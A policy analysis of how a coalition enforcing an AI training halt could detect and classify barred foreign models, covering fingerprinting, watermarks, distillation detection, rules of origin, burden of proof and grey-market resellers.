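Many developers don't publish their weights, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The researchers send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated control models, and compare the first token of each answer. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 45% of prompts and with the most similar control model on 30%. If chance can't explain the gap, they conclude that the suspect is derived from the possible parent.

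The researchers tested more than 600 models with 3,000 prompts each. Between 90% and 95% of the models they identified as derived really were, and they found 80% to 90% of all derived models. They got similar results with 500 prompts by choosing them more carefully.

Using more prompts did not always help, because it uncovered more real links but also more similarities unrelated to descent, such as those between models trained on similar data or for the same specialised task. The choice of control models mattered even more. With only four control models, fewer than 10% of the identifications were correct in the more varied of the two collections. An agency would have to compare a medical model with other medical models, or it might mistake shared medical language for evidence of descent.

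The largest models in these experiments had four billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade detection, as does *Stemma* (2026), a more recent method that relies only on the suspect model's answers. That assumption is reasonable for a company checking its own software, but a market ban would give people a reason to evade detection.

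*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's training data. Developers usually shuffle the data, and a model memorizes the later examples slightly better. The tester takes a sample of the original model's training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities. An unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, because the order was random.

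The effect is small, but it adds up over many examples. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was 10^-8 or less in all but six cases. The researchers used about 100,000 tokens for each model in one family and five million for each model in three others. They could still detect the link in a model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but they needed 256 million tokens of queries to do so.

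The test would be hard to use in enforcing a market ban because only the original developer knows the training order, and a barred developer has no reason to give it to an agency looking for copies of its models. The test would be more useful to a company in a member country that wanted to prove that a product came from its own, permitted model.

### Deliberate watermarks

A developer can also watermark a model. One way is to train it before release to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can later check a suspected copy. Another way is to mark the model's text by having the software that runs it slightly favour certain words. A detector that uses the same rule can find the pattern in a long enough passage.

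Watermarks have the same problem as the training order, because a barred developer would gain nothing by marking its models for the coalition's inspectors. Nobody can add a mark to copies already in circulation. Zhang and colleagues write that watermarks require extra training, can make a model worse and can sometimes be removed. Fine-tuning often destroys text watermarks even when nobody intends it to, according to research that Kuditipudi and colleagues cite.

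The coalition could require its own developers to mark their models, so that a mark would be evidence that a model was legal. But someone could train a barred model to imitate the mark, and a member's model that lost its mark through ordinary fine-tuning would look foreign.

### Signs of distillation

Comparing weights doesn't reveal distillation. The student (the distilled model) can start from random weights instead of the teacher's, so Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent. Any evidence of distillation has to come from how the student behaves.

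Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train their own models for comparison, some on the suspected teacher's written reasoning and others only on correct answers. They then measure how well the suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning and check which group it resembles. At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 2% of cases, the test caught every distilled model. But this was a preliminary study with one teacher and one type of student, both small. An agency would have to train new comparison models for each case, which would be expensive for large models.

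Rawat, Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call it "highly challenging" to identify the teacher from the student alone (*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, 2026). They had more success when they also had an earlier version of the student, because they could see which possible teacher's outputs the newer version had moved towards. An agency could order a company inside the coalition to hand over an earlier version, if one exists, but it would have to rely on a company outside to cooperate.

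A third approach tests whether particular questions were used to distill a model. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilled models choose their words with near certainty more often when answering questions that were in their distillation data. To use this test, an agency needs to know or guess which questions the developer used.

All these methods also have to distinguish deliberate distillation from ordinary overlap. Models are trained on websites that now contain a lot of AI-written text, so one model can come to resemble another without anyone planning it. Rawat and colleagues say that the lineages of modern models are already heavily entangled, which makes it hard even to test a detection method.

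### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

In a 2025 dispute, a fingerprint failed to settle whether one model came from another. On 30 June Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. On 4 July an anonymous account called HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub, claiming an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 2.5 14B. The author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

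HonestAGI measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention system, the part that relates words to one another. Plotting these measurements from the first layer to the last gives a curve for each model. The correlation between the two models' curves was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. The author also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab said it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the usual rules.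 That could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without using its weights.

The correlation of 0.927 is harder to explain away, but it isn't proof. People argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Those scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, which makes 0.927 look suspicious. But the range came from HonestAGI's own analysis, which no neutral organisation was in a position to repeat. The author then deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. Much of the public still doesn't know whether Huawei started from Qwen's weights, borrowed only its code, or trained a model that happened to look similar.

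The answer would have made no difference under a ban by country, because both companies are Chinese. If a developer in a member state had released Pangu, the developer's right to sell it might have depended on that one number. The coalition would need a laboratory that both sides accepted and a test whose error rate was known before the dispute began.

### False alarms in a large market

Even a good test makes many mistakes when it searches a large market for something rare. Suppose the coalition checks a million models, of which 10,000 (1%) derive from barred ones. A test that detects 95% of these will flag 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000, that adds 9,900 false alarms.

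*Share of flags that are correct = 9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 9,900) = 49%*

The agency would have 19,400 flagged models, more than half of them wrongly flagged. It could use a flag to open an investigation, but hardly to take a product off the market. The share of correct flags would be 91% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but only 24% with a rate of 3%.

Most published experiments are too small to show which of these rates is realistic. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false accusations in 107 comparisons, but a tool that made them in 1% of comparisons would do equally well about a third of the time. Derived models are also much more common in research collections than in this example. They made up 383 of the 531 models in Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection, so the 90% to 95% accuracy reported there would not hold in a market where only 1% of models are derived.

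The agency could first narrow the search. If it used other evidence, such as an unexplained jump in quality, to pick out a group in which a fifth of the models were derived, 96% of the same test's flags would be correct. It could also run a second test on everything flagged. If the second test had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, 99% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, both tests might wrongly link two models that were trained on similar data.

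Zhu and colleagues' exact test avoids most of this problem where it applies. Comparing a million models with 1,000 barred ones takes a billion comparisons. If the agency acted only on p-values below 10^-12, it could expect a false alarm in about one such search in a thousand. All the related pairs in their experiment had p-values far below that limit. False alarms would remain a serious problem for hosted models, models of different designs and distillation.

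### Signed training records

The coalition could instead require developers to prove where and how they trained each model. This would address the question of origin, which can't be settled with fingerprints, and shift the burden of proof from the agency to the seller.

Such a record would rely on two common tools. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a document. Before training, the developer would record hashes of its data and software. During training, it would save a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the data centre would sign each copy's hash together with the time, the location and the number of chips in use. After training, a cloud company could check whether the model it had received matched the signed record.

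Inspectors could verify the record by repeating small parts of the training. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has invented 100 of them. If inspectors rerun 20 stretches chosen at random, which takes 2% of the original compute, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one that doesn't produce the recorded result. They would always have to check the first stretch, to make sure the model started from random numbers and not from somebody else's weights. They would also have to compare each saved copy with the next, because a developer could swap in a foreign model at a single point.

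Fingerprints could help with these checks by exposing false records, such as one listing a model as trained from scratch when its weights match those of a barred model. Kuditipudi and colleagues' method can check a declared training order in the same way. Using it, they found evidence that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented. They propose that developers could protect trade secrets by disclosing the order of only part of their data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

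A training record can show which text a model learned from, but not who wrote that text, so a developer could still include answers from a barred model. Most existing models also could not meet the requirement, because their developers kept no such records. The coalition would have to exempt them or remove them from the market along with the barred ones.

The greatest difficulty is trust, because a signature proves only that somebody with the key signed. The coalition would have to trust the data centre's operator, the maker of any chips that hold keys, and the inspectors who repeat the training. Under MIRI's draft, members already accept inspectors and put most of their chips in monitored facilities, so they could keep reliable records with little extra effort. Developers outside the agreement would have no such arrangements. A middle-power coalition might have to rely on American chipmakers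 to vouch for American AI companies. In a case like Pangu's, Huawei could produce a signed record showing that it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend chips, but the coalition would still have to trust Huawei, which would have made the model, the chips and the keys.

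## When does a modified, merged or distilled model still count as foreign?

Even if a laboratory proved that a product descends from a barred model, the coalition would still have to decide whether the product counts as foreign. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm who opposes a ban on Chinese models, asks in an Atlantic Council commentary how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a version of it that somebody later hosts in Europe. Customs officials have long answered similar questions about goods with rules of origin, the legal tests for deciding which country a product comes from.

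### How customs law decides

When several countries have worked on a product, American customs law usually assigns it to the last one that substantially transformed it. The Supreme Court explained what this means in a 1908 case about corks that Anheuser-Busch, a brewer, had imported and then cleaned, steamed and coated for its beer bottles. The Court ruled that they were still the same corks, because a new article must have a "distinctive name, character, or use". In 2016 a trade court reached a similar conclusion about a torch that Energizer assembled in Vermont, almost entirely from Chinese parts.

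A new name doesn't show that a model has changed, since anyone can rename a file. A company can also give a model a new use within days, for example by fine-tuning a general chatbot to write radiology reports. Character is harder to judge, because it could mean the weights, which light fine-tuning barely changes, or the abilities, which may change a great deal. In the Energizer case, the court also asked whether the parts already had a fixed purpose when they arrived. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, so an importer could argue that fine-tuning had transformed it.

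In rulings on government purchasing in the 2010s, American customs officials treated software written abroad as American if engineers in the United States had compiled it, or converted the programmers' code into a form that computers can run. By the same reasoning, a company could download barred weights, compress and repackage them, and sell the result as a local product. The comparison is imperfect, because weights need no such conversion before they can run. Many trade agreements list minor operations, such as packing and diluting, that never change a product's origin. A coalition could add renaming, file conversion and quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, to such a list.

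Other rules require a minimum local share of a product's value. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a car generally has to get 75% of its value from those countries to avoid tariffs. The usual formula is:

*Local share = (price − value of foreign parts) ÷ price*

A test based on the foreign share of a product's value fails when the foreign part is free. If a startup charges $50 a month for an app that runs on downloaded Chinese weights, the weights cost nothing, so the app counts as 100% local. If officials instead valued the weights at what it cost to train them, the same app might count as mostly foreign.

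Officials also have to decide how to count parts that are themselves mixed. In 2023 a trade panel ruled that once a major car part qualifies as North American, the carmaker may count its whole value as local, including any foreign pieces inside it. The same rule for AI would let companies evade the ban by merging a barred model repeatedly. Suppose at least half of a model's weights must come from permitted models. A company merges a barred model and a permitted one in equal parts, and the result qualifies. It then merges that result equally with the barred model, and does the same with the new result. Each merge counts as half permitted, but the barred share rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. The coalition would therefore have to trace every merge back to the original models.

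American export controls also use a share of value, to decide when a product made abroad is still American enough to need a licence. They generally apply if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than 25% of the product's value, or more than 10% if it is going to a country such as Iran or North Korea. A coalition could use a similar test to bar any product with more than 25% barred content, but it would have the same difficulty valuing free weights.

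### The tests drafted for AI

The October 2026 DeepSeek order for American civilian agencies has the broadest wording of any rule in force. Legal 500 quotes its requirement to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order doesn't define "implementations". The phrase clearly covers a product with a DeepSeek model inside. It could also cover an accounting program whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with the code, even if the finished product contains no part of the model.

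Published summaries of the US order on DeepSeek differ on which products it covers. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) describes tools built on DeepSeek's models, while Legal 500 tells contractors to look for anything "created using DeepSeek". On Legal 500's wider reading, the order would cover products made with DeepSeek's models but not containing them. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up as unworkable a similar restriction on products made with barred substances but not containing them.

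The order's two duties also differ in scope. As IBTimes UK explains, the purchasing ban covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal duty also covers third parties' products. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy an American company's DeepSeek-based software and then have to remove it at once. This is probably careless drafting, but a market ban with the same mistake would invite lawsuits.

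Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill covers models "substantially derived" from listed ones by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Naming the methods removes some doubt, though "substantially" sets no percentage. The section is not law. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), also only a bill, covers software built on barred models.

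According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many American agencies, would let contractors use only "American AI Systems". The clause would exclude any AI component that a non-American entity made or controls, but it doesn't explain when a system counts as "developed and produced" in the United States. Hawley's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), defines technology broadly enough to include hard drives and cloud services supplied to run AI. Its import ban depends on whether the technology was developed or produced in China, so the status of a Chinese model retrained in America is open to argument.

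Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The limit determines who must carry out a provider's duties, so companies have a reason to stay below it. If the same limit decided whether a model was foreign, companies modifying foreign models would want to exceed it, and could do so by running extra training that did little for the product.

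The American export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, did not restrict published weights, even for models trained with more than its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It also mostly exempted private models that companies had fine-tuned from published ones, unless the extra training was large compared with the original. It extended American controls to powerful models trained abroad if the training used advanced American chips.

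### One model, nine answers

Suppose a non-member developer trains a base model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its weights. A company in a member state fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth as much. The company then merges the result, in equal parts, with a member's model that took 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train from scratch. Finally, it distills the merged model into a small one, which starts from random weights and takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

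The example leaves out two problems. Under MIRI's draft, members could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, so the fine-tuning would already break the rules. Averaging the weights of two models also usually works only if they have a common ancestor, so the member's model would probably descend from the same barred base. Both parents of the merged model would then be foreign.

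The table shows what each test would imply if the coalition adopted it and listed the base model as barred. Percentages are the base model's share of total training compute.

| Test | Fine-tuned | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial transformation | probably foreign | unclear | probably local |
| 25% limit, by price | local | local | local |
| 25% limit, by compute | foreign (91%) | foreign (75%) | local (0%), or foreign (75%) if the teacher's training counts |
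| DeepSeek order's wording | foreign | foreign | foreign |
| Section 1651 | foreign | foreign, if half is "substantial" | foreign, if the teacher's influence is "substantial" |
| China FIREWALL Act | foreign | foreign | unclear |
| American draft contract clause | foreign | foreign | probably local |
| European one-third test | foreign | unclear | local |
| Withdrawn 2025 export rule | not controlled | not controlled | not controlled |

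Most of the tests give the same result for the fine-tuned model. The exceptions are the price test, which assigns no value to free weights, and the export rule, whose threshold is about 25 times the total compute in the chain.

The merged model is half foreign by weight, 75% foreign by compute and 0% foreign by price. The guidelines for the European test require a modification to use more than a third of the base model's compute. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost none. Even if officials also counted the fine-tuning and the training of the member's own model, the total would be 10^24 FLOP, which is exactly a third.

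The European test can give the opposite result for the fine-tuned model if the company doesn't know how much compute went into the base model and can't estimate it. The guidelines then replace the ratio with a fixed limit, which for a base model of this size is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The company used nine times that amount, so it would become the provider of a new model. Under a market ban with this rule, a barred developer could help its models pass as local by keeping its training compute secret.

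The tests give the most conflicting results for the distilled model, which inherits the base model's abilities but none of its weights, and took less than 1% as much compute to train. It also costs the least to run of the three, so it could spread furthest. A compute rule that left out the base model's training compute would let developers remove a model's foreign status by distilling it.

### When a member's model is the teacher

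In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

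If a US-led coalition assigned a distilled model to its teacher's country, a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers would count as partly American, and its developer could claim access to the American market because it had copied an American product. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat barred content as making a model foreign without ever treating members' content as making it local. Huizenga's bill avoids the question by punishing the company that did the copying, regardless of how its model is classified.

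The Straits Times notes that American developers tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems, though copying a leading model without permission breaks their terms of use. Schnapper-Casteras likewise argues that the concern should be how a company got access to the teacher model, for example through fake accounts. That makes sense for a dispute over intellectual property, but in a halt the coalition would care about the abilities a model gained, which would be the same with or without the teacher's owner's permission.

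A one-way rule would be especially hard on middle powers. The internet is full of text from American chatbots, so nearly every recent model in a middle-power coalition has trained on some output from a barred one. A percentage limit on such text wouldn't distinguish accidental exposure from deliberate copying. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. If each had 5,000 tokens, they would total 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. Ordinary web pages could easily contribute more AI-written text than that by accident. The law would have to depend on whether a developer had collected a barred model's answers on purpose, and enforcing it would mean searching the developer's records and questioning its staff.

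### Weights, data, compute or owner

Which feature should decide origin depends on the purpose of the ban. If members mainly want to reduce outsiders' income, ownership is the natural choice, because it shows who gets the money. Section 1635 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the same defence bill, has a broad definition of control that a coalition could borrow. Under it, somebody controls a company if they hold at least 20% of its votes, have a seat on its board, can appoint or dismiss its staff, or direct it by contract or informal agreement. All three models in the example would be local under this test, and the base model's developer would earn nothing directly from any of them. Cursor's Composer 2 would be American despite its Chinese base.

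A model can do the same things whoever owns it, so ownership is a poor guide to danger. If members want to keep dangerous systems out, they should count a model as foreign when its weights derive from a foreign model's. Distillation would need a separate rule. Fingerprints can usually link a fine-tuned or merged model to its parents, so officials could enforce a rule based on weights better than one based on data or compute.

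A test based on compute fits the purpose of the halt most closely, because members want to know whether somebody trained the model outside their supervision. An outsider that rented monitored chips in a member state and obeyed the limits would pass, while a member company that secretly trained abroad would fail. But a model's weights don't show where it was trained. The hardware test in the withdrawn American rule would work even less well, since any Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips could count as American.

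Data is the only one of the four criteria that covers distillation directly, and it is the hardest to check. A workable law would probably judge models by their weights when officials can inspect them, and by ownership when the model is a hosted service whose weights stay hidden. Developers would also sign a declaration that they had not deliberately trained on a barred model's outputs. A developer could still lie, but prosecutors could punish the false declaration if the developer's emails later exposed it.

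A strict weights rule would hurt middle powers the most, because they would lose national models, such as K2 Think, that are built on foreign ones. A US-led group would lose products built on Chinese weights but could keep using American weights. If the United States and China both joined, hardly any popular model would derive from a barred one.

### Who has to prove it

The United States already has a law that makes importers prove where goods came from. Since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has presumed that forced labour went into anything made by a company on a government list, or made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The law sets no minimum share, so customs can stop a whole shipment of shirts over a little Xinjiang cotton. To bring such goods in, the importer needs "clear and convincing" evidence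 that nobody used forced labour. More often, importers try to show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security regularly updates the list and added 43 entries in August 2026.

A halt coalition could similarly presume that a model is foreign if it comes from a listed developer, matches a barred model's fingerprint or has no known parent. This would solve the agency's worst problem, which is that somebody else holds the evidence about training, but the seller would then have the same problem. Solar companies had to trace their panels back to the quartz used to make the silicon, but they could at least threaten to switch suppliers. A two-person company that fine-tuned a free model from Hugging Face has no contract with the stranger who uploaded it, and the stranger may not know what the model was derived from either.

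The presumption would also make false alarms more harmful, because every developer whose model was wrongly flagged would have to prove the test was mistaken. Large companies could pay for lawyers and a second laboratory, but many small ones would withdraw the product.

Other American rules require less. Contractors under the DeepSeek order must make a "reasonable inquiry", which the federal purchasing rules define as a search of information they already have, with no audit required. A contractor that honestly doesn't know its software contains DeepSeek has complied. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, anyone who wants a model taken off the Act's list would have to provide credible evidence that no foreign adversary controls or influences it, according to PYMNTS.

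According to Mondaq, the law behind the DeepSeek order gives affected parties 30 days to respond to a recommendation against them and, if an order follows, 60 days to appeal to a federal court. The government may not notify a small company that sells a derivative model, so the company might learn of the problem only when a customer cancels.

Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate bill shows how a coalition could put the heaviest duties on companies that can bear them. The section concerns the security of AI models and would apply to contractors with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. To be covered, a contractor must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a developer that has. The Pentagon could require these contractors to get information from the developers whose models they use, and the contractors would have to confirm every 90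 days that their reports were still accurate.

To make compliance simpler for small developers, the coalition could publish a register of permitted base models and their fingerprints. A developer would name the model it started from and sign the distillation declaration, and the agency would check the weights with a quick scan like Bin Adil and Aamir's. The presumption would apply only if the scan result was inconsistent with the developer's account or the model had no registered parent. Someone who trained a small model from scratch would have to show training records instead. Developers who had already built on an unlabelled merge would often have to start again from a registered model and would lose what they had spent on the old one.

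## How would barred AI get in through intermediaries?

Barred AI can reach users through intermediaries such as a cloud company that hosts the model, a reseller, the developer's own subsidiary or a software maker that builds the model into a product. A register of permitted models helps only if companies name the model they started from, but some will have a reason to lie and others won't know which model it was. No country has banned all foreign AI, so the best evidence comes from American companies that use Chinese models legally and from people in China who use American models that aren't on sale there.

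### A Chinese model under an American name

When Anysphere released Composer 2 for its coding tool Cursor in March 2026, it advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" but didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer using the name Fynn found Kimi's name in a request that Cursor sent, and posted the finding. An Anysphere vice-president soon confirmed the connection, and a co-founder said the company should have disclosed it from the start.

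Anysphere's carelessness made the discovery possible. The company had blocked this kind of inspection on its previous model, and it quickly blocked it again. It also hadn't renamed the model, as Fynn jokingly pointed out. Under a ban, a company hiding a barred model would surely rename it.

Anysphere said about three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its own further training. That is about three times what went into the Kimi base, so under the European one-third test Anysphere would count as the provider of a new model. VentureBeat suggests Anysphere may have broken Kimi's licence, which requires some users to credit the model. A coalition couldn't rely on such licences for disclosure, because neither company would want to display the credit if the model were illegal.

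Airbnb had hidden much less. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). The public learned the scale of Airbnb's use only from the House committees' report in November. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

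Large American cloud companies openly host Chinese models. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release in January 2025. A coalition could easily stop this, because the models appear in the companies' public catalogues. But a customer can rent ordinary computing capacity and install a barred model's weights itself. To detect this, the cloud company would have to scan its customers' private files for fingerprints of barred models, which banks and hospitals would strongly resist.

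Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. If either company secretly kept using its Chinese models after a ban, the ban would fail to keep them out, but their developers would still earn nothing from that use.

Rehosting isn't always free, however. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Anysphere used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot didn't say how much it received. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so developers may earn more from rehosting in future. A ban would probably end most of these payments even if the use continued, because a company hiding its use of a barred model would be unlikely to sign a contract for it.

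### Resellers

The largest known grey market in AI sells American models to people in China. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how "transfer stations" abroad pass customers' requests to Anthropic and return Claude's answers (Qian, 2026). Customers pay in yuan, usually 70% to 90% less than the official price. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and technology companies.

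Anthropic has tried to stop resellers by checking locations, verifying phone numbers and requiring foreign billing addresses. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live picture of their face. Qian found that each new check created businesses that get around it, including agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for somebody else. When Anthropic closes an account, resellers can replace it within hours. In February 2026 it reported that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

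National usage figures can reveal some of this trade. In April 2026 Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person, which Qian suggests is partly due to Chinese users. That figure alone proves little, because Singapore is also a rich country with many technology companies, but a coalition could look for similar anomalies in third countries' purchases.

Resellers keep prices low by sharing subscriptions among many customers and exploiting free trials. Some use stolen credit cards, as another post by Willison (2026) notes. Resellers may also sell records of customers' conversations as training data, though Qian could not verify how common this is. Some deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

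*Real Money, Fake Models* measured how often this happens. In papers from two 2024 AI conferences, 21 (23%) of the 92 projects that used language models through an API had used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers followed these links to other projects and identified 17 resellers. Individuals whose identity nobody could verify ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 later shut down.

The researchers then tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. Of these 24 services, 11 (46%) failed a fingerprint test, and another three gave answers unusually far from those of the official model. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the test wrongly failed genuine services 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm. But the trials used only six services, and the results from three resellers may not apply to the other 14.

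Two of the three resellers offered a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4, a small model from China's Zhipu. If a US-led coalition barred Chinese models, a customer who paid for an American model could therefore unknowingly receive a Chinese one.

The fingerprint test did not detect the most dangerous failure. It identified the model at all three resellers as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each reseller's version answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. If a ban pushed doctors or lawyers towards such resellers, they could end up with less reliable AI than they had before.

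A barred developer would earn little from resale at grey-market prices. Suppose coalition customers spend $100 million a year on its API before a ban, and 40% of that use continues afterwards through resellers at a tenth of the official price. The customers would pay $4 million, and the developer would receive no more than that unless the resellers paid it out of other income. The formula for developers' losses counts only revenue as leakage, so leakage would be at most about 4%, even though 40% of the use continued.

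The Chinese grey market is a poor guide in one way, because Anthropic wants to stop the resellers, while a barred developer would want to help them. It could sell at the normal price to a wholesaler in a third country without checking who the wholesaler's customers are. The developer would keep nearly all its revenue from those sales, and the coalition would get no help from the developer's customer checks.

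### Subsidiaries and companies that move

Foreign companies can also buy or sell AI through a local subsidiary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In response, Anthropic in September 2025 barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region. An Anthropic executive said the revenue loss would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. A loss of $200 million would be about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

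In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese companies were still getting access to Claude. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises the findings. Ant Group gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its company in Singapore. ByteDance did not provide access itself, but it let engineers expense personal subscriptions. The ownership rule should have caught Ant's accounts, but it is much less useful against ByteDance's scheme because the customers are individuals, who have no shareholders.

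A market ban would reverse these checks, because coalition companies would have to find out who owned their suppliers. This is easier in some ways, since they can require a supplier that wants a large contract to produce its accounts. But the result of an ownership test depends heavily on how officials count the shares.

Suppose the ownership limit is 50%, and a barred developer owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a software firm in a member state. The software firm is allowed if officials multiply the two stakes, because the developer then owns 36% of it, but barred if they check whether each company owns a majority of the next. American financial sanctions use the second method and add together the stakes of all sanctioned owners, so that several of them can't avoid the rule by each holding a small share.

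A developer can also control a company without owning it, for example through a contract that lets it choose the managers. The broader definition of control in the Senate's defence bill would cover this, but officials would have to read the contracts, and some agreements might be informal.

Some companies move to another country entirely, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. The AI video company HeyGen began in Shenzhen and now has its headquarters in Los Angeles. Such a move helps a halt only if the developer moves its research too and obeys the training limits.

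Moving to Singapore would help a Chinese developer get around a ban that named China. If the ban covered every country outside the agreement, the move would help only if Singapore had joined.

A subsidiary that sells barred models is a worse problem for the coalition than a secretly rehosted copy, because the developer can collect the profits as dividends or licence fees.

### Models several suppliers deep

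Composer 2 also shows that a model can pass through more than one company between its developer and its users. A bank whose programmers used it in March 2026 had a contract with Anysphere. Anysphere used Fireworks to run and train the model, and Fireworks got the model from Moonshot. The bank could have checked every company it paid directly without finding a Chinese one.

The House committees attribute much of the difficulty to the fact that a company can download weights without any commercial relationship with the developer, so no invoice or contract shows what it is using. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year from the leading website for open models. Qwen alone is the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review.

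These figures suggest that many products contain Chinese models, but they don't show how many people use them. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while a researcher may download ten and use none. A company's own records can also be incomplete. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, but it counted only those with computing and serving costs of at least $5,000. That left out smaller experiments, one of which could later become part of an important product.

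The developer may earn nothing from embedded use if the supplier at the start of the chain runs downloaded weights. If that supplier calls the developer's API instead, every use of the finished product may bring in money. The table compares the effects of the main channels when a ban fails to close them.

| Channel | Does the developer earn money? | What reaches coalition users? |
|---|---|---|
| Rehosted weights | usually not, unless a licence or partnership requires payment | the barred model, perhaps modified |
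| Resold API | yes, but little if resellers abuse cheap accounts | the barred model, or a substitute |
| Subsidiary or relocated company | yes | the barred model |
| Model inside other software | yes if the software calls a paid API, otherwise often not | the barred model, often without users' knowledge |

A US-led group without China would mostly have to deal with rehosted Chinese weights. It might fail to keep many of them out but still deny their developers most of the income, though the developers earned little from free weights to begin with. Middle powers would have to deal with American models, the best of which are closed, so nobody can rehost them without the developer's cooperation or stealing the weights. Any continued use would have to go through resellers, subsidiaries or software that calls an American API, all of which can pay the developer. A coalition led by both superpowers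 would have fewer foreign models to look for, but those models could get in through the same channels.

### Checks, declarations and audits

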